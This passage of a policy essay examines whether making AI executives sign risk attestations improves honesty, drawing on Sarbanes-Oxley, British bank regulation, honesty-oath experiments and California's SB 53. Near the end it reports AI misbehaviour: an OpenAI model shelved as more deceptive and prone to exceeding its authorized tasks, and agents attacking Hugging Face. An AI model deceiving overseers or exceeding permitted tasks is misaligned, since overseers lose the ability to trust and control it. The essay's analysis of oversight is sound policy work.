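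This wording makes the officer accountable for the decision to call the model acceptable. If she privately agreed with the memo, she would be lying when she wrote "I believe", and her messages could prove it. The definition of "unreasonable" removes an ambiguity that might have protected her. An investor would struggle to show that she had hidden the dissent, but she has to give a reason for rejecting it, which other experts can criticize.

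But if she is sincere and wrong, this statement is harder to attack than the original. Larkhill would have disclosed the dissent and released the model anyway, and a rule against misleading statements couldn't do much about it.

If the memo explains how to get past a safeguard, Larkhill could publish a summary instead, as long as it included the estimate of 1 in 100 and the reason for it.

### A range with a method and an expiry date

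The third version presents the estimate as a range and limits how long anyone should rely on it:

> Our five assessors' estimates of the yearly risk range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. The median is 1 in 10,000 and the mean is about 1 in 450. We compare the median with our limit of 1 in 1,000. The mean exceeds that limit. This statement covers the version of Lark 4 released on March 1, 2027, and expires on September 1, or sooner if we substantially modify the model. If we learn that any part of it is wrong, we will publish a correction within seven days.

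Anyone can check this arithmetic, and Larkhill can't hide its choice of method. The company would probably not want to publish the sentence about the mean, which is a good reason to make companies choose their method before the estimates arrive. If Larkhill's framework had specified the median in advance, critics could have challenged the choice then, and "below our limit" would now be a statement of fact. If the framework had specified the mean, the officer couldn't have honestly signed the original attestation.

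The attestation has an expiry date because its evidence can go out of date. Cotra thinks it is hard to confidently bound the risk even over months, so six months may be too long. The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill, would similarly have verifiers report at least every six months, or sooner if new information or capabilities invalidated an earlier finding. After an early report, the developer would have seven days to describe its response.

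A duty to correct covers mistakes that nobody noticed when the officer signed. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic retroactively revised its rating for one category of chemical and biological risk after disclosing an eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter. An honest statement can still depend on a safeguard that isn't fully working. But breaking Larkhill's promise to correct its statement wouldn't make the attestation perjury if the officer meant to keep that promise when she signed. A statute would therefore have to impose the duty and a penalty, and specify whether Larkhill may keep running the model after the statement expires.

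Readers may trust these numbers more than they should. The five estimates are guesses that differ by a factor of 1,000, and their mean is also a guess. A company can also influence the result by choosing the assessors. If Larkhill replaced the fifth assessor with someone who answered 1 in 10,000, the mean would fall from about 1 in 450 to about 1 in 4,000, although the model hadn't changed. A regulator could make this harder by approving the assessors in advance, or by requiring the company to report every estimate it commissioned.

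Lawmakers can combine versions. The officer could swear to the facts and sign a separate, unsworn statement of her belief, and the framework could fix the averaging method before any assessor gives a number. She would then risk prison for lying about the 400 tasks or the five estimates, but not for trusting the wrong assessor.

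## Whether signing changes how a company assesses risk

The most damaging evidence against Larkhill, the invented developer, was a memo that one of its assessors chose to write. The real cases also depended on what people had written or filmed before anyone accused them. A law that makes officers sign could therefore make false statements easier or harder to prove, depending on how signing changes what people record.

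One prediction is that an officer who could go to prison will demand better evidence. She will ask to see all five estimates instead of only the middle one, get sub-certifications from the people who ran the tests, and write down how she answered each dissent, because those notes are her best defence. The opposite prediction is that her company will become more careful about its records than about its models. Staff will write less down, send bad findings to lawyers, hire assessors who rarely report serious risks, or stop discussing catastrophe. Both could happen at once, leaving the company with more signed approvals and fewer candid emails.

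No government has required some AI developers to sign sworn risk judgments while exempting similar ones, so the closest evidence comes from company accounts, British banks and experiments on lying.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley makes executives sign

In June 2002, after accounting scandals at several large American companies, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the chief executives and chief financial officers of 947 companies to swear that their recent financial statements were accurate. Officers who couldn't had to explain why, also under oath (Hirtle, 2006, *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*).

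Congress made certification permanent that summer in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 302, which the SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* put into effect, requires both officers to certify every quarterly and annual report. They state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also take responsibility for the controls that produce the information. Section 906 requires a second, shorter certification and makes it a crime to sign one knowing that the report doesn't comply. The maximum sentence is 10 years, or 20 if the officer acted wilfully.

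Neither certification is sworn, but the maximum prison sentence under Section 906 is four times the usual maximum for perjury. Lawmakers can therefore threaten officers with long sentences without requiring an oath.

Richard Scrushy was the first chief executive to stand trial over these certifications. He had founded HealthSouth, an Alabama chain of rehabilitation hospitals, and prosecutors accused him of directing a fraud of about $2.7 billion. All five of the company's former chief financial officers pleaded guilty and testified against him. Scrushy said they had deceived him, and in June 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count. Four years later, an Alabama judge applying the lower civil standard of proof held him responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

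The acquittal shows that a signature does not prove what the signer knew. Prosecutors still had to prove that Scrushy knew the accounts were false, and he could blame the people below him. *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, a law-journal comment, argues for criminalizing recklessness as well. That would let prosecutors convict some signers without proving knowledge, though recklessness is harder to apply to an AI forecast than to a set of accounts.

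The certifications did affect one of the five. Weston Smith, the chief financial officer in the summer of 2002, testified that he had balked at signing a false certification that August. He signed it anyway, but the following March he went to the authorities. This partly fits the optimistic prediction. But Smith already knew the numbers were false, and an AI officer who is unsure about a risk estimate would have a less obvious reason to refuse.

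### Whether investors learned anything

If investors had learned something new from the signatures, share prices should have moved when officers signed. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, tested this on the 688 companies that faced a deadline of August 14, 2002. They found no significant reaction to either the companies that certified or the few that didn't, and called certification a "non-event". "The market had already sorted out which were good or bad," Haslem said in a news release from Florida State University (2007). His explanation is plausible because the companies that failed to certify were already bankrupt or had well-known accounting problems.

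Hirtle found a different result for 40 bank holding companies, all of which certified on time. She estimated that certification raised their share prices by 0.85 to 1 percent beyond what general market movements would explain. The gain on the day of signing was statistically significant only for banks that signed at least five days early, perhaps because the first few signatures reassured investors about the other banks. Analysts' forecasts of these banks' earnings also varied less in the following year. Her explanation is that outsiders find it hard to judge a bank's loans, so they learn more from an officer willing to vouch for them.

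Others disputed the "non-event" finding. Griffin (2003), in a letter to the SEC about research with David Lont, pointed out that good and bad reactions can cancel out in an average. He and Lont measured the size of price movements in either direction and found unusually large ones around the key dates. They also criticized Bhattacharya and colleagues for including the certification days in their measure of normal price movement, which makes an unusual day harder to detect. But Griffin thought investors were reacting partly to uncertainty about what certification would cost, so the movements don't necessarily show that investors trusted the accounts more. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006), another study of the same order, found that share prices rose on average when officers certified under oath.

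It isn't surprising that these studies disagree, because they all examine the same summer, when investors also had bankruptcies and a major new law to think about. The bank result is probably the most relevant to AI, because outsiders know even less about an unreleased model than about a bank's loans. But a bank officer can have her staff check the loans before she signs. An officer at an AI company can check the test results but not the chance of a catastrophe, so outsiders can't learn as much from her signature on the estimate. Researchers also can't tell from share prices whether anyone inside a company checked more carefully, so they have to look at what companies did.

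### Moving the deception somewhere else

A company that wants to report higher profits can change its accounting choices, for example by assuming that more of its customers will pay their bills. Accountants call this accrual-based earnings management. The company can also cut research, advertising or maintenance until the quarter ends, which they call real earnings management. Real earnings management can do more damage, because the company goes without the work it cut.

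Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, estimated how much 8,157 American companies manipulated their earnings through accounting choices and through business decisions between 1987 and 2005. Manipulation through accounting choices rose until 2002 and then fell significantly, while manipulation through business decisions did the opposite. The same pattern appeared among companies that had only just met an earnings target, which had the most obvious motive. Cohen and colleagues concluded that companies had switched to a method that cost shareholders more but was harder to detect.

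Later work has weakened this conclusion without overturning it. *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?* (Pincus, Wu and Hwang, 2020) supported many of the original findings but reported that the trends depended on some choices of method and that an attempt to replicate the study had "mixed success". *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* contradicts the conclusion more directly, finding that real earnings management fell after the reforms and stayed lower, while accounting manipulation fell at first but later returned to its old level.

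It is also hard to know how much of any change came from the signatures. Sarbanes-Oxley introduced new rules for auditors and internal controls at the same time, and executives had just watched Enron collapse. Cohen and colleagues cite a study of the certification requirement by Lobo and Zhou (2006), which found that companies reported their earnings more cautiously afterwards. The optimists would expect this caution from nervous officers, but the other reforms could also have caused it.

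AI companies could do the kind of switching that Cohen and colleagues describe. An officer who no longer dares to misreport a failed biological test could replace it with an easier one. She could call a new model a minor update so that it needs fewer tests, or have engineers train the model on questions like those in the test. Her sworn statement would be accurate, but the company would know less about the danger than before. A regulator could make this harder by setting the main tests in advance and requiring developers to explain any change.

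Companies that choose to sign may differ from those required to. *Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that companies whose officers voluntarily certified their accounts were less likely to inflate earnings. Signing may have made them more honest, but it seems at least as likely that honest companies were more willing to sign. If so, a voluntary AI attestation would help the public identify careful developers, and making it compulsory would remove that signal.

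### When subordinates sign too

Sarbanes-Oxley requires only the top two officers to certify results, but Compliance Week reports that many companies also have lower-level staff sign sub-certifications, partly to let chief executives "breathe a little easier". This is some of the clearest evidence that personal exposure makes officers ask for more from their staff, though it doesn't show that what the staff provide is any better.

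FindLaw's *Please Sign Here*, a guide for companies, warns that sub-certification can leave nobody sure where responsibility stops. Lowe, Pope and Samuels (2015), in *An Examination of Financial Sub-certification and Timing of Fraud Discovery*, tested a related worry in an experiment. Participants considered a subordinate who knows that a superior has committed fraud. Those who were told that the superior had also signed a sub-certification that there was no fraud felt less personal responsibility to report the fraud and were less willing to do so. It made no difference whether the subordinate discovered the fraud before or after the company filed its reports with the SEC.

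The experiment measured what people said they would do, not what they did. Fraud is also easier to recognize than a disagreement about risk. The effect could be larger for AI, because an engineer who thinks an estimate is too low can more easily tell herself that the manager who signed knows better. A sub-certification can also hide a doubt, as the "green sheet" did at Davis-Besse.

The form could allow for this by asking each subordinate not only to sign but also to write down the strongest evidence against the conclusion. An officer who received five blank answers about a dangerous model would have reason to be suspicious.

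### Lawyers and friendly assessors

Researchers can't tell from company accounts how many memos went unwritten. Cybersecurity offers better evidence. After a data breach, a company usually hires investigators to find out what went wrong, and people suing the company want to read the findings. The company's lawyers try to protect them with attorney-client privilege, which keeps many communications made for legal advice out of court, and with related protections for material prepared for lawsuits.

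Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, insurers, investigators and others for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that after a data breach, lawyers often limited what investigators wrote, discouraged them from recommending improvements, and restricted who inside the company could see the conclusions. The company's own security staff could therefore miss the lessons of the breach. Interviews can't show exactly how common this is, and the lawyers were acting out of fear of lawsuits, not because anyone had signed a certificate. But an AI officer who signs a safety statement would also give people something to sue over, so her lawyers would have the same reason to interfere.

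The Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that attorney-client privilege protects what people tell a lawyer but not the underlying facts. A developer couldn't hide a failed test by emailing the log to its lawyers, but it might be able to hide a memo asking them what the failure meant. An investigator would need that kind of document to find out what the officer believed. A law can reduce this problem by requiring the company to keep certain records, as New York's cybersecurity rules do, or by making the officer list every estimate she received.

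A company can also avoid bad news by choosing who looks for it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment that tested this with factories in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit even when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

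The Gujarat finding probably applies to AI better than most of the accounting research does, because a developer that picks its own assessors has the same power over them as the Gujarat plants had over their auditors. Verifiers under the proposed FRONTIER Act could face the same pressure, because the developers they check would hire them. The remedy applies only in part, because nobody can remeasure a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe the way someone could remeasure smoke in Gujarat. A regulator could assign assessors at random and have others repeat their tests, but it would still have to take their overall estimates partly on trust.

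### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

Britain has tried to make bank executives personally accountable without relying mainly on signed statements about results. Its Senior Managers and Certification Regime began in banking in March 2016 and later spread to insurers and other financial companies. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the company breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can penalize the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The "certification" is the company's yearly check that certain other employees are fit for their jobs.

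The Senior Managers and Certification Regime is a closer parallel to AI risk than Sarbanes-Oxley is, because it concerns how well a manager handles a risk, not whether a reported number is right. The Bank of England's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) was favourable. According to Regulation Tomorrow's 2020 summary of the same title, it found that senior people were taking greater responsibility for their actions and that regulators could more easily hold them to account. About 95 percent of the companies surveyed thought the regime had a positive effect on individual behaviour.

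That percentage deserves some scepticism. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, points out that the survey covered 120 companies, less than a tenth of those under the regime. The companies were also telling their own regulator whether its rules worked. For an earlier review, Britain's other main financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, interviewed only 45 people at 15 banking companies, according to Behavox's *FCA Releases SM&CR Banking Stocktake Report* (2019). Surveys and interviews can't show how managers would have behaved without the regime. The 2020 evaluation also found some unintended consequences, including a lack of diversity in recruitment, according to DLA Piper's *PRA evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime*. Companies that recruit only people with familiar careers might have fewer people willing to challenge the usual view of a risk.

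The government has since decided that parts of the regime cost too much. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* (2025) proposed reducing the burden without weakening the regime's overall effect. In October 2026 the two regulators proposed ending formal certification for about 139,000 people, which could save companies £229.9 million a year (EconoTimes, *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People*, 2026). An AI law that made hundreds of engineers sign forms every year might draw the same complaint. Holding a few named executives responsible for taking reasonable steps would be cheaper, and the British surveys weakly support this approach.

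### Whether a promise makes people more honest

Signing might also make people feel more obliged to be honest. In 2012, Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people were more honest when they signed a form at the top, before filling it in, than when they signed at the bottom. In one experiment, car insurance customers who signed at the top reported driving about 10 percent more miles than those who signed at the bottom, although higher mileage could raise their premiums. Some government agencies changed their forms as a result.

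The same five researchers and two colleagues later tried to repeat the finding, and in 2020 they reported six new studies with almost 5,800 participants, in which signing first had no effect. The following year the research blog Data Colada showed that somebody had fabricated the insurance data. The recorded mileages, for example, were spread almost evenly up to 50,000 miles and then stopped, which is not how real mileages are distributed. Ariely, who had supplied the data, denied fabricating them. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in September 2021. Lawmakers therefore have no good reason to think that moving a signature to the top of an AI attestation would make officers more honest.

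The content of a promise seems to matter more. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* reports a test by Zickfeld and colleagues of 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. According to Young's account of the experiment, participants earned money from online tasks and then reported their earnings, on which they owed 35 percent tax. They could lie without consequences. Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance significantly, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points compared with no oath. The other eleven had no significant effect.

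Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior* notes that court oaths usually come with penalties, which makes it hard to tell what the promise itself contributes. The tax game, a large experiment, had no penalty, and some oaths still worked, which is encouraging. But the participants knew exactly what they had earned. A similar oath might help an AI officer report truthfully that the model failed two tests. It is much less likely to help if she has sincerely talked herself into a low risk estimate, because she wouldn't feel that she was lying.

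Research on accountability is more relevant to that problem. In their review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people think more carefully when they know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to a well-informed audience that cares about how they reached it and whose views they don't know. People who learn this only after committing themselves tend to defend what they already think. Most of the studies reviewed were laboratory studies of ordinary judgments, so they may not predict what a chief technology officer would do. But they suggest that a signature on release day comes too late to improve an assessment. An officer who knew from the start that she would have to defend her reasoning to an outside expert would probably do better.

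### Whether SB 53 rewards silence

California's SB 53 doesn't require a signature, but its ban on materially false or misleading statements exposes AI companies to some of the same liability. Critics worry that this discourages them from discussing catastrophic risk. People with unusual views may feel the most pressure to stay silent, since they have the most reason to doubt that a court would find those views reasonable.

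Supporters reply that the law requires reports, so companies can't stay completely silent, and that a penalty for lying in those reports does more good than harm. This is a fair defence of the law as a whole, but the incentive to stay silent remains where speech is voluntary, as in interviews, blog posts and conversations with journalists. Executives are also most likely to say what they think in these settings, instead of what lawyers have approved.

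The incentive is probably weak, though. The maximum fine is $1 million, and companies already had commercial reasons not to frighten customers. Anthropic kept publishing risk reports after the law took effect, and devoted 90 pages of the filing for its first share offering to risks. But securities law rewards warnings, so the filing shows only that companies will discuss disaster when saying nothing carries more legal risk. A researcher could test the effect by counting how often executives discussed catastrophe in interviews before and after January 2026, but the many AI incidents that year would complicate the comparison by giving executives other reasons to discuss it.

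A company can also stay silent by not publishing a report. In September 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had accused OpenAI in February, alleged that the company had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one of "loss of control" dangers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the allegation is correct, the missing assessments fit the pessimistic prediction, but they are also consistent with an ordinary delay or a disagreement about what the company had promised.

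A developer can reduce its exposure more safely by promising less. ARI, an advocacy group, objects that SB 53 sets no minimum standard for a company's commitments and lets the company drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy. A company that worries about breaking a promise to run six tests can promise four instead. This resembles the switch that Cohen and colleagues described, because the company's statements become more reliable while its conduct gets worse. Rules about honesty can't prevent this without a minimum standard for the tests.

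### Who can safely object

ARI also notes that SB 53 has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a concern to the Attorney General, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to investigate, provided they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally, and share the reports with their officers and directors at least quarterly.

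That last duty counteracts the temptation to keep bad news from the person who signs. An officer who received a quarterly report about a failed test would struggle to claim that she hadn't been told. If she arranged not to receive the report, she might be wilfully blind.

California's whistleblower protection has gaps. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible and weakened safeguards critics had wanted. An engineer outside the safety team may not qualify even if she discovers the problem. An assessor whose only complaint is that a risk estimate should be ten times higher may struggle to show a "specific" danger. The list of protected recipients doesn't include private evaluation groups such as METR, although their staff may be the outsiders best able to understand a complaint.

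The last gap became more important in October 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) noted early reports suggesting that some of the information may have gone to an outside AI safety organization.

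The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, addressed to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said they feared the company's statements about the dismissals had left former colleagues "afraid to speak" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026).

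OpenAI hasn't explained publicly what the researchers shared, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company has to be able to protect real secrets, such as a method for getting past its safeguards. But even if OpenAI's account is right, a safety researcher who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong may tell METR less to be safe. OpenAI could reduce that fear by stating clearly what its staff may tell evaluators. Nobody has linked the dismissals to an attestation or to SB 53, so the dispute isn't evidence about the effect of signing. It is still relevant because an officer's sworn statement can be no more reliable than the information her staff are willing to give her and the outside assessors.

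### The model that OpenAI held back

A few days before news of the dismissals broke, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of results from its own tests. Reuters reported the decision on September 28, 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

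This counts against the most pessimistic view of AI companies. OpenAI ran tests that could produce an unwelcome result, and when they did, it gave up a planned release, even though no officer had to swear that the model was safe. Fear of the law may still have contributed. The company was under heavy scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack, and the California Attorney General served it with a subpoena that same month. A customer backlash against a deceptive model would also have been expensive, so it is impossible to say how much each reason mattered.

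If a developer shelves a model and never releases it, SB 53 doesn't require a public transparency report. If the developer keeps using the model internally, it sends summaries of any risk assessments to the state, and the public may never see them. Outsiders could therefore be least likely to see the most informative bad results.

### Changes since SB 53 took effect

None of this is direct evidence that SB 53 has changed how companies assess risk internally since it took effect in January 2026. Public documents can't easily provide that evidence, because a longer report might reflect better legal advice rather than better tests. The law was partly meant to fill gaps like this. Ziosi and her co-authors say it aims to produce more evidence about AI risks to inform later policy, and they think California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

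A good study would compare assessments from before and after the law took effect. It would count the tests each company ran, how often assessors disagreed in writing, how often lawyers edited the findings, and how often a bad result delayed a release. It would also need similar developers that the law doesn't cover, for comparison. These would be hard to find because any company that trains a frontier model probably wants customers in California.

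Outsiders would also need access to the files. In a lawsuit that no court has decided, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. If this is true, even a state investigator with subpoena power has not yet seen the records that would show how one of the largest developers assesses its risks.
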